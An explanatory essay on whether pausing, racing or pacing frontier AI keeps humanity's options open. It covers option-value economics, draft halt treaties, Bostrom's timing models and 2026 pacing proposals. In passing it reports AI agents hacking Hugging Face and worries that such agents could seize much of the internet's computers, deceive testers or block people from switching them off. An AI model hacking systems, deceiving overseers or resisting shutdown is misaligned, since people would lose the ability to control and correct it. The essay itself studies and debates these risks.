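# Disputes over which AI strategies preserve future options

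## What option value means, and why it depends on the baseline

Option value is the value of being able to choose later, after learning more, instead of committing now. Economists worked out the idea in the 1970s for decisions such as whether to develop wild land, and people now often use it in arguments about frontier AI (the most capable general AI systems at a given time). Governments, companies and campaigners disagree about whether to halt development of these systems, race to build them first, publish them or pool the work. Each side says its plan keeps humanity's choices open.

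People disagree about whether the leading developer should stop training more capable models for a year. Those who want a pause say it should, because the year would keep open a choice that nobody can get back once uncontrollable systems exist. Those who want democracies to stay ahead say that stopping would pass the choice to an authoritarian rival. Supporters of open weights (a model's learned parameters, published so that anyone can download, run and alter it) care more about who owns the models than about when they are trained. They say that a pause that leaves the best models with a few companies also leaves those companies in control of everyone else's options. Those who favour a joint project, which would merge frontier development into one body run by one or more states, say that a company stopping alone preserves very little, since its competitors carry on.

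They cannot all be right about the same year, but they can all be reasoning correctly from different premises. The economics of option value makes it fairly easy to see which premises matter.

### A factory worth waiting for

The formal idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and to the economist Claude Henry, who published on the same problem that year. The problem concerns an owner who can develop a tract of land now, or leave it alone and decide again later. Development is permanent, and the benefits of preservation are uncertain but will become clearer with time. An analyst who compares only average benefits and average costs will favor development too readily, because that comparison leaves out the gain from deciding with better information, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. Avinash Dixit and Robert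 Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* presents a closely related theory for business, in which a chance to invest works like a financial call option, which is the right, but not the duty, to buy an asset at a fixed price.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives the exact definition. Quasi-option value is the expected value of holding off and then deciding with the new information, minus the expected value of holding off and then deciding without it. Let A be what going ahead turns out to be worth in the second period, and B what continuing to hold off turns out to be worth. Then

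QOV = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

where E is the average over everything that might prove true. To the left of the minus sign, the decision-maker picks the better action in each possible world and the averaging comes afterwards. To the right, the averaging comes before a single pick. The difference is never negative, since being free to use information cannot make the decision-maker worse off.

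*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The firm discounts future money at 10 percent a year. Building today is worth $300, because the expected income is worth $1,100 and the factory costs $800. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386 in today's money. So the firm should wait, even though building today would make money on average.

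A firm that waited but learned nothing would go by the average price and build next year anyway, which is worth $273 today. Waiting and learning is worth $386, so by Traeger's formula the quasi-option value is the difference, about $114 using unrounded figures. But waiting also forgoes a year of profit, which is why waiting without learning is worth less than the $300 from building now. The net advantage of waiting over building now is therefore $386 minus $300, or $86, which is what Dixit and Pindyck mean by option value. Much confusion in arguments about AI comes from quoting the gross gain from learning as if it were the net gain from waiting.

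Waiting is not always better. Pindyck calculates that if the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the revenue lost by waiting would outweigh the benefit of seeing next year's price. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, make the same point about land. An irreversible project may still be the right one, and irreversibility is a drawback to weigh along with the others.

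### When waiting is worth anything

A delay has option value only if the other choice is irreversible, information will arrive, the option stays available in the meantime, and whoever holds it can use it well. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a manual on cost-benefit analysis, stresses irreversibility and learning. A landowner can often take the other two conditions for granted, but an AI developer can't.

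Irreversibility comes in degrees. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* (MichaelA, 2023) proposes asking how much an action's effects would fade if people stopped sustaining it, and how much people could undo those effects if they tried. The extreme case is lock-in, where later people can no longer change a state of affairs. For example, a company can usually cancel its contract for an AI tool it regrets buying, but a government can't reverse the creation of an AI system it is unable to switch off.

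Waiting to learn is useful only if new information arrives and bears on the decision. If a year passes and nobody knows more about whether advanced AI is controllable, the developer faces the same choice and has lost a year. Delay can also make the action itself safer, a benefit people often conflate with learning. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) separates the two, treating the time to develop safeguards as an addition to the value of finding out how dangerous a technology is.

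Both depend on what people do with the time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that divides its compute (the specialised chips used to train and run AI, and time on them) between customers, capability research and safety research. In Gan's scenario, putting all compute into safety research halves the danger from a model of given ability every 2.9 months. A one-year stop spent that way gives about four halvings, which reduces the danger by a factor of about seventeen. If safety research is half as productive, the same year gives about two halvings, a reduction by a factor of about four. If the laboratory spends the year serving customers and does no safety research, the danger doesn't fall. Nobody has measured the true rate, and Gan fitted the scenario to the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, so these figures are best read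 as showing how much the result depends on an unknown rate.

Waiting also makes sense only if the option will still be available afterwards. Pindyck notes that a firm may be unable to delay if a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one. Suppose we add to his factory example a chance that a competitor takes the whole market during the year of waiting. Waiting is then worth $386 multiplied by the chance that the competitor stays away, so the firm does better to build today if the chance of entry is above about 22 percent. Gan cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. On those estimates, a one-year stop would use up the whole lead.

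Finally, somebody must be able to act on what they learn. A developer that discovers after a year that stronger models are too dangerous has gained little if investors can force it to continue, or if no government can stop its competitors. This is why Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, emphasises what he calls building the brakes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which means creating the means to restrain development if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt, similarly describes an "off switch" that humanity would first build and then probably use. Someone can support creating the means to stop development while remaining undecided about whether to use them.

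### Information that comes only from acting

Unlike the landowner, an oil company often does not learn by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil exploration off the California coast, where the way to find out whether a structure holds commercial quantities of oil is to drill exploratory wells. When only action produces the information, the case for some action is stronger, and a limited trial can be better than both waiting and full commitment.

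In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) models this over two periods, with harm showing up only through use and wider use making a warning more likely. For illustration, suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, and there is a 30 percent chance that AI proves harmful, in which case it also does damage of 3 in each period. Second-period results count nine tenths as much as first-period ones, and adoption can't be reversed. Waiting a period and then adopting fully is worth 0.09, because nobody learns anything by waiting. Adopting fully at once is worth 0.19. Adopting at 60 percent, and going further only if no warning appears, is worth 0.28.

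If we change only one assumption, so that laboratory tests settle the question during the first period without any adoption, waiting is worth 0.63 and any early adoption lowers the total. Gans identifies this assumption as the main difference from Acemoglu and Lensman (2023). Their paper, *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assumes that society learns with time and concludes that adoption should be gradual. Neither assumption seems right for every AI danger. Misuse by the public may show up only in public use, while a laboratory could in principle detect a model's tendency to deceive testers before the public uses the model.

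Koh and Sanguanmoo model both kinds of learning at once. A regulator caps how far a technology may scale in each period and revises the cap as evidence comes in. They prove that this rule, an adaptive speed limit, gives the best worst-case guarantee when the regulator doesn't know what the firm has privately learned or how much its interests differ from society's. It is also the only such rule that the regulator would never later want to drop. The proof concerns one firm and one regulator, with no foreign competitor, so it supports going slowly only where waiting doesn't eliminate the option.

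*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models companies deciding when to install AI. In the model, a pilot beats waiting exactly when the expected value of the capability it builds exceeds its cost, and the company can always abandon the pilot and lose no more than that cost. Whether frontier training has any such limit on losses is disputed. The pause proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that development must stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will develop. If that is right, a training run meant as a trial could itself cause the disaster. If dangerous capabilities instead appear gradually and in weaker models first, training in small steps is how developers would find them.

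### Three premises that change the verdict

The baseline is what happens if nobody takes the proposed action. Every claim that a plan "preserves options" compares it with some baseline, often an unstated one. In Carlsmith's example of two countries, the chance of human extinction is 50 percent if yours builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if the other does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the other country will rush whatever you do, rushing lowers the risk by ten points and gives you more say over the world that survives. If it will hold back when you do, rushing raises the risk by forty points. The technology is equally dangerous in both cases, and only the belief about what the other country will do has changed. Depending on that belief, a one-year stop can be the most cautious option available or a pointless sacrifice.

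A threat model is an account of which harm people fear, who or what would cause it, and how. Which action counts as irreversible depends on the threat model. If the fear is loss of control, an outcome in which humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems, then training the next model is the irreversible action and stopping is a way to wait. If the fear is that an authoritarian state will gain a permanent lead, then stopping for a year is the irreversible action, because the developer falls behind. The OECD chapter describes the same problem in climate policy, where postponing controls avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. Carlsmith takes both AI fears seriously, and adds that international restraint may itself concentrate power. Someone who holds both fears has no neutral action available, and can't apply the advice to "keep our options open" without judging which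 loss would be worse.

Option value also depends on whether the options belong to a firm, a state or humanity. Suppose the leading company stops and a competitor in the same country, two months behind, carries on. The company has given up revenue and influence over how the next models behave, so stopping has destroyed some of its own options. Its government has lost almost nothing, because a domestic firm still leads. Humanity has gained perhaps two months. Koh and Sanguanmoo's firm captures more of the gains than society does, or bears less of the harm, and so may press on when everyone else would prefer to wait. A company that says it is keeping options open by staying at the frontier may therefore be right about its own options but wrong about humanity's.

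### Who will hold the option

The most serious objection to option-value arguments is that future decision-makers may be unable or unwilling to choose well. It arose in a debate about human extinction. Someone unsure whether the long-run future will be good might still want to prevent extinction, because survivors could reconsider later. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a post that collects several versions of the objection, replies that in the worst futures people would lack the power or the wish to reconsider. If they had both, the future would probably not be so bad. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, whom the post quotes, think most of the expected harm lies in futures run by indifferent or malicious agents, including misaligned AI, which would make worse decisions than people would today.

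In the widget factory example, all of the $114 gained from learning comes from the branch in which the price falls and the firm declines to build, because in the other branch it builds either way. If the managers in charge after a price fall would build regardless, the quasi-option value is zero and waiting is worth $273, so the firm should have built at the start, which was worth $300. An option to refrain is worth something only if people would refrain in the bad case, however good their judgment is on average.

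Still, this argument supports discounting option value, though not necessarily to zero. In the factory example, waiting is still better if the chance that the managers decline after a price fall is above about 24 percent. Lukas Gloor, whom the post quotes on the critics' side, gives the best reply on the larger question. He calls the usual argument naive but lists the parts he thinks still hold. Even careful successors would have some dangers left to reduce. They would know more about the world, and might discover considerations that change which dangers matter most. And if many people came, after long reflection, to value what a large future could contain, that would be some evidence that the future would be better than it looks now. Gloor concludes that option value deserves real weight, though it is not overwhelming.

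A reader of the post added that its title claims too much, since the argument covers only preventing extinction and not other ways of keeping options open. That seems right, and it matters for AI strategy. After a one-year stop, most of the people deciding would be the same as now, with whatever virtues they already have. The post's argument has more force against a plan that changes who decides, such as one that puts a new central body in charge, relies on the winner of a race to give the choice back, or gives everybody the same powerful model, whether or not they are careful.

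## Halting frontier development to keep choices open

A pause is a halt to training more capable models, for a fixed time or until a condition is met. It is much like the choice of Arrow and Fisher's landowner to leave the wild land alone and decide again later. Supporters of a pause argue that if developers build superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than humans at every cognitive task, and lose control of it, nobody gets a second attempt, because the system could stop people from switching it off or building a better one. Governments can end a pause whenever they choose, so superintelligence can still be built later.

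The argument for a halt does not require disaster to be likely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from a team at MIRI, treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as reason enough, and notes that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against far smaller risks. But the argument depends on the halt being temporary and on the world being no worse placed when it ends than when it began. Both assumptions can be checked against some evidence about treaties, chips and governments.

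### From a fixed pause to a conditional ban

In an open letter published in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. No leading laboratory adopted the pause.

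The demand had changed by October 2025, when tens of thousands of people signed the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do this safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

A six-month pause expires by default, while a conditional ban stays in place until someone lifts it. The ban is therefore better at preventing development from resuming before anyone is ready, but it carries a greater risk that development never resumes. Someone must also decide when the ban's two conditions are met. Scientists disagree about AI risk, and the public in one country may consent when the public in another does not, so whoever decides will in practice control the option to resume development.

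### A treaty that stops training

Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition, sit as the first members of its Executive Council, and recruit as many other states as they could. The coalition would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs). It would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and would leave smaller ones alone. The ceiling is low, since by the draft's figures the Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times that much computation to train its R1 model, and OpenAI used about five times that much for gpt-oss-120B, a model it gives away. People could keep using existing models.

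Checking compliance mostly means tracking chips, because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised ones that only a few factories can make. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory. Anyone whose chips had more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility, where inspectors would check whether the chips were running an existing model or training a new one. Inspectors would need constant physical access at first, though the MIRI team hopes that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later do much of the monitoring. The team rejects voluntary registration because each superpower would assume that the other was hiding chips.

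The coalition would also ban some research. The team regrets this part most, but proposes it because researchers have been finding better methods so quickly that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without asking permission. A single discovery can cut the requirement even faster. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut it about sevenfold on its own. The draft would therefore outlaw work on more capable general models, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Enforcement would include interviews with researchers who have the relevant skills, whom the team estimates to number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

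The team leaves the conditions for lifting the restrictions open to debate but suggests several. Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, would need a years-long record of success, and experts would have to agree that its methods work on superintelligence. The world would also need strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build the system cautiously. All this could take decades. The team thinks a five-year halt might reduce the danger substantially but still be too short.

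The treaty proposal acknowledges many drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI capabilities, industry and financial markets would suffer, inspections might expose secrets, and governments could abuse some of the new powers. The United States would also give up its technological lead, and it would lose options as a result, because a country that is ahead can choose when to slow down, while under the treaty it would need its rival's agreement to speed up again. The proposal argues that racing toward superintelligence is more dangerous than any of this. Someone who thinks developers will probably manage to control the technology has much less reason to accept these drawbacks.

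### A deal that lets development resume in steps

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, proposes a delay with a planned end. The scenario follows its authors' recommended policy, Plan A, year by year. Superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the policy and in 2040 with it. Its authors call for a "verified slowdown" (quoted in Axios' *First look*, 2026), with a full stop only at certain points.

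The deal is between the United States and China, with other countries joining later. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the plan, explains why China might sign. China's leaders would have similar fears about the technology, and since the country is behind, an enforced tie would improve its position. The United States would give up its lead, which is the concession it also makes in MIRI's draft.

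The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, then locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side could inspect. By the plan's estimate, investigators could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. The monitoring technology would take a year or two to prepare. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's director, put the cost of the initial hardware at less than $10 billion, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data centre.

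Data centres that serve customers would keep users' conversations private, and slow connections between the chips would make training new models there impractical. Data centres for research would have to publish what they do. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that this openness would let outsiders check safety claims and let other companies catch up, so that no single firm or country controlled the most powerful systems.

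Development would resume under a ceiling on capability, which both countries would raise together and at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AI about as able as the best human experts. Guards and monitoring systems would keep these models inside secure data centres, so that nobody had to assume the models were trustworthy, and the models would spend years working on alignment. Around 2040, if everyone was very confident that alignment was solved, governments would give aligned AI systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence would follow. Otherwise, the pause could go on indefinitely.

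Plan A would keep open the choice about superintelligence while settling many others. In the scenario, by 2036 or 2037 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs, and governments are limiting the economy to one doubling a year. People who lived through that could hardly return to the world of 2026, even if the two governments never took the last step. That step is also meant to be permanent, though Plan A offers a chance to take it late and with much better information. Even then, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent.

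### Whether a halt can be undone

To preserve options, a halt must be easy to lift deliberately without being likely to end by accident. These requirements conflict, and each of the two designs has trouble meeting at least one.

If the agreement collapses after several years and factories have kept producing chips, the parties will restart the race with far more computing power than they had before. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much would make AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much about ten times as fast. If going from automated AI research to superintelligence would have taken twelve months when the deal began, it would take about four months after a tenfold increase and little more than one after a hundredfold increase. People would then have less time to notice and correct a mistake than if they had never paused, but they would also have several more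 years of safety research. Which effect is larger depends on how productive that research was.

Plan A includes a mechanism for returning both countries to roughly the computing power they had at the beginning if the deal breaks down. Each new data centre would have a switch that let either government destroy its chips. For anyone who distrusts the switches, Kokotajlo suggests a crude substitute, in which the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada. If the deal broke down, each country could easily seize the other's data centres, so the owners would destroy their chips first.

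Knowledge about AI would still grow during a halt, however, and Plan A requires laboratories to publish what they learn. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project scenario, one reader argued that researchers would probably find a way to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make limits on data centres useless. A reply pointed out that the plan does try to slow progress on algorithms. The reader also wanted secrecy, with American and Chinese officials working in each other's laboratories. Another participant objected that once both governments knew of such a method, each could run superintelligences in secret, and neither could check on the other. MIRI's research ban deals with algorithms more directly, but it restricts scientific freedom more and would still let factories make chips. MIRI's team considered dismantling the chip industry, which a country that broke the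 agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild. The team chose the milder version so that people could keep using today's AI.

A halt can also fail because governments lose interest in it. Alexander gives arms control treaties as examples. The American and Russian agreements on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, until Russia suspended the last of them in 2023 and it expired in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. If an agreement has a 5 percent chance of collapsing in any given year, it has about a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years but only a 21 percent chance of lasting thirty. A longer halt also gives cheats more time. Plan A calculates that a country which hid 1.5 percent of the chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. Meanwhile ordinary hardware keeps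 improving, until a university's computers might be enough to train something dangerous. For these reasons Plan A aims for the deal to finish its work within a decade or two. MIRI's halt, which could last decades, looks fragile on the same reasoning, although its research ban is meant to slow the improvement in methods that makes cheating easier.

The opposite failure is a halt that nobody can end. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) includes among the ways a pause could backfire that a moratorium politicians presented as brief becomes a permanent ban, perhaps without anyone ever voting for one. MIRI's draft seems more exposed to this risk than Plan A, which has a timetable for raising the ceiling. The draft's conditions call for expert consensus on a problem that experts may never agree they have solved, and a member of its two-country council that was benefiting from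 the halt would have a reason to keep finding the evidence inadequate. But under Plan A, officials who have promised the public a rising ceiling may find it hard to keep it in place when a safety test goes badly.

Either halt can keep choices open only if it happens. Semafor wrote that the plan reads "a bit like a fairy tale" in which leaders set aside politics and greed, and the team behind it puts the odds of adopting something like it at 5 to 20 percent. MIRI's team says plainly that the political will is missing, and proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Bostrom warns that if governments pause too early and nothing seems to come of it, they may refuse to pause later, when it would do more good. MIRI's team replies that waiting also uses up the chance to pause. Chips spread, secret facilities become more likely, and once a model that can automate AI research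 exists, governments have to police how people run models as well as how they train them. Both points seem broadly right to me, but neither establishes the best time to pause.

### Would the same argument have stopped the industrial revolution?

All large changes are hard to reverse. If that were enough to justify waiting, it would also have justified delaying the industrial revolution and most of the material and moral progress of the past three centuries. Alexander supports Plan A but takes this objection seriously. He describes preventing technological progress as historically one of the worst bets a society can make, and observes that everyone who has opposed a technology thought their own case was special.

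One reply to the comparison with industrialisation is that caution might have been reasonable in 1760, given what people knew, even though industrialisation turned out well. Another is that a delay would have taught people little, since they had few ways to study the consequences in advance. I think the more useful reply is that industrialisation spread over generations and from country to country, so people could see what factories did to towns and workers, and legislatures could respond. The case for halting AI assumes that a single failure could leave people unable to respond at all.

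The objection defeats the general rule that society should delay large changes to preserve its options, but not the narrower claim about loss of control. It does show that the narrower claim needs a lot of evidence. Unless there is a serious chance of creating a system that no one can control, a halt would be like holding back any other useful technology, and there is little historical support for doing that.

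### What delay costs people now alive

About 170,000 people die every day. At that rate, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay to superintelligence, and a sufficiently capable system might have prevented many of those deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

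His simplest model considers only the life expectancy of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 with it, which is what people could expect if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching at once is better than never launching when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the enormous gain. If success extended the 40 years only to 60, the limit would be 33 percent.

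Few people propose never building superintelligence, so the more important question is how long to wait. Suppose the risk is 20 percent and a year of safety work removes a tenth of it. Waiting a year lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. But about one person in 40 dies during that year, and each of them loses an 80 percent chance of a much longer life, an average loss of 2 percentage points across the population. At that level of risk, waiting and launching are about equally good. Bostrom's fuller calculation also discounts the future, assumes a better quality of life afterwards, and allows for people's dislike of gambling with their lives, yet it gives nearly the same threshold. With an initial risk of 50 percent and the same rate of safety progress, the best time to launch is after about eight years, when the risk has fallen to 20.6 percent.

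If safety work achieves nothing, the best choice is to launch at once or never. If it progresses extremely fast, a short wait is enough. Long delays are best when progress is slow but still worthwhile.

Bostrom then also assumes that safety research will go much faster once researchers have the actual system to study. In the case below, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with roughly human abilities across the board, becomes available after five years. Until then, safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year. The rate rises to 70 percent a year for the next few months, drops to 25 percent for the year after that, and then falls further. The figures, from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, give the best launch date relative to when AGI would have become available by default.

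| Assumption | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development speed is fixed | 1.5 months later | 3.6 months later | 1.3 years later | 3.0 years later |
| Development can also be sped up | 4.7 years earlier | 3.7 years earlier | 11 months earlier | 3.0 years later |
| Ordinary death rates double | At once | 3.6 months later | 1.3 years later | 1.3 years later |
| Ordinary death rates fall to the post-AGI level, and the future is discounted less | 4.6 months later | 3.2 years later | 6.3 years later | 6.3 years later |

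The second row conflicts most sharply with calls to halt now. For all but the highest risk shown, the best course is to hurry towards AGI and pause when it is ready, because researchers learn fastest at that point. The oil company drills a test well for the same reason. This strategy works only if developers can safely study an AGI-capable system before releasing it, and MIRI's team denies that they can count on this.

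Bostrom also models safety tests, which may show that a system is better or worse than expected. The best plan is then to let the test results determine when to launch, rather than fix a date in advance. Depending on the assumptions, tests bring the average launch forward by up to two years or push it back by nearly as much. They raise the expected value by at most 3.6 percent, though Bostrom notes that he assumed infrequent and rather insensitive tests. This gain is Traeger's quasi-option value in another setting, and it likewise disappears if decision-makers ignore what they learn.

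Supporters of a halt have several good answers. The model counts only people who already exist. When future generations count too, as they do in a 2003 paper by Bostrom himself, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction. The simplest version also counts only expected years of life, so it treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies the same as a certainty that 97 percent of people die while the rest live for 1,400 years. Most people would surely refuse the second, and many would refuse the first. Medicine can also keep advancing during a halt. In Plan A, human-level AI cures various diseases during the 2030s, which moves the world towards the last row of the table, where longer waits are best.

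Pausing when AGI is ready, as Bostrom prefers, would also be difficult in practice because the leading developer would then have the most to gain by continuing. The pause would need monitoring and an agreement prepared years earlier. This timing is therefore another reason to build the means of stopping now, though Bostrom says his analysis implies no particular policy.

Some people would give human survival even less weight than Bostrom does. If AI systems replaced humanity and built a flourishing civilisation, an impartial utilitarian might regard the loss as much smaller than if an asteroid had killed everything. An argument for delay based on the value of the far future must then also assume either that human survival matters in itself or that such systems would create less value than humans would. Nobody has good evidence about how much value they would create. That uncertainty still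 gives some support to waiting, because humans can hand control to AI later but can't take it back once they have lost it.

### Who would control the inspectors

Enforcing a halt takes power, and the people who hold it may use it for other things. Bostrom warns that a strong apparatus of control could push the future in a totalitarian direction, and that an exemption for national security would move the most advanced work into the military, where there is less democratic oversight. The MIRI draft accepts that centralised computing, monitored training and lists of researchers could all serve an authoritarian government. But it argues that without a halt, one to ten people could end up controlling the most powerful technology in history if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it.

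Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) answers the charge in more detail. Factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, much as American manufacturers and pharmacies already do for controlled medicines such as Xanax. Ordinary people would keep their laptops and phones, because training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all those in the world. If production of consumer devices roughly doubled, governments might have to limit it or require chips that can't train AI.

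Alexander admits a larger loss of freedom, since the plan would ban new open-weight models from 2030. In exchange, it would make companies publish their methods, and its authors predict that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter as much computing power as the leader. But a government could pass the ban without the publication rule, and Alexander says he is less confident than the authors that the exchange would work. A reader of the project's announcement suggested that a government convinced of the danger might instead take over the AI companies.

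The comparison with medicines is persuasive about the burden on ordinary people, but less so about who ends up in charge. A pharmacy inspector cannot shut down an industry, whereas under Plan A either Washington or Beijing could halt the work of any AI data centre covered by the deal. Other countries would get computing power and a share of the wealth, but Alexander describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". That may well be better for India or Brazil than an uncontrolled race between American companies, though two governments that Indians and Brazilians did not elect would still decide when to resume development.

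## Slowing down without stopping: the pacing plans of 2026

Pacing means limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance without halting them. Developers would keep training stronger models but take longer over each step and spend some of the extra time on safety. Supporters say this keeps more choices open than a halt would, because people keep getting the benefits of AI and a rival has less chance to overtake. By the end of November 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted some form of pacing but disagreed about what to limit.

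### Preparing to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the research. The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the software developer Simon Willison later gave the number as 1,324.

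Most employees did not sign the letter. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a tally that about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. But the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the letter.

The letter does not call for a slowdown yet. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed it without knowing whether slowing down would ever be necessary, because he thought it negligent to have no plan for how to do it. Mowshowitz held a similar position until July, when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. He opposed forcing laboratories to slow down but wanted governments to start preparing to do so, because he thought there would be no time to prepare once the need was obvious.

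Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the letter understates the danger. He says some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2 to 20 percent and others at more than 90 percent, and that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed that way about its safety. He also doubts that the "security measures" and "oversight" for which the signatories want more time would contain a self-improving superintelligence. If he is right, the tools are still worth building, but people would need them for a much longer stop than most signatories seem to have in mind.

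The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, examined the letter's argument and found the evidence mixed. IFP notes that Anthropic's own tests suggest its Mythos models improved faster than the earlier trend, but that the research group Epoch AI had found no general speed-up by August 2026. Even full automation of AI research might only keep progress going at its present rate. IFP therefore proposes conditional pacing. The government would specify in advance which kinds of automated research are dangerous and at what level. A company that crossed the threshold would have incentives to move staff and compute from that research to serving customers or improving safety. Under this plan, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

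IFP also sets conditions for anything the government does now. A measure should restrict only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and should not slow the spread of existing AI. It should be worth having even if automated research turns out to be harmless. It should not penalise the more careful companies and countries, or create a regulator that would be easy to misuse.

IFP groups some of its recommendations under the heading "Create option value for international cooperation". The United States would use its AI talks with China, which began in September 2026, to draft shared guidelines for managing very rapid progress and to discuss how each side could check on the other. Countries with national AI institutes would do similar work together. These steps would not commit anyone to slow down. Much of the technical work still has to be done. For example, power meters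 on a data centre might show whether its chips are training or running a model, but nobody knows whether an operator could disguise the difference. IFP thinks the threat of legal action might be enough to enforce a limit inside the United States today, but that an agreement between rival states would need much stronger verification.

This preparation would cost little compared with what is at stake. IFP's largest request for an existing agency is at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Preparation may protect the option to continue as well as the option to slow down, because an unprepared government facing a frightened public may impose a crude measure, such as a ban on new data centres. The weak point is the threshold. If automated research speeds up progress as much as the signatories fear, officials may have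 only weeks to notice that a company has crossed it, agree that it matters and act.

### Amodei's case for slowing now

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), went further than the letter he had signed and said companies must slow down. He still thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models about what goes wrong and why. Amodei believes that if developers had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk.

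In Arrow and Fisher's terms, he is saying that a delay in 2023 had almost no quasi-option value, because people would have learned almost nothing by waiting. That may be true of alignment research, but it is less convincing for the other purposes a delay could have served. Amodei adds that slowing down would give the public time to decide how society should use AI. Governments could have started work on that, or on verifying an agreement, without advanced models to study.

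Two developments changed Amodei's view of the present. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. He says it began to speed up progress across the industry in the summer of 2026. The other was the Hugging Face attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over a large share of the computers on the internet.

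His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult for competitors to arrange, so governments would have to help.
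3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

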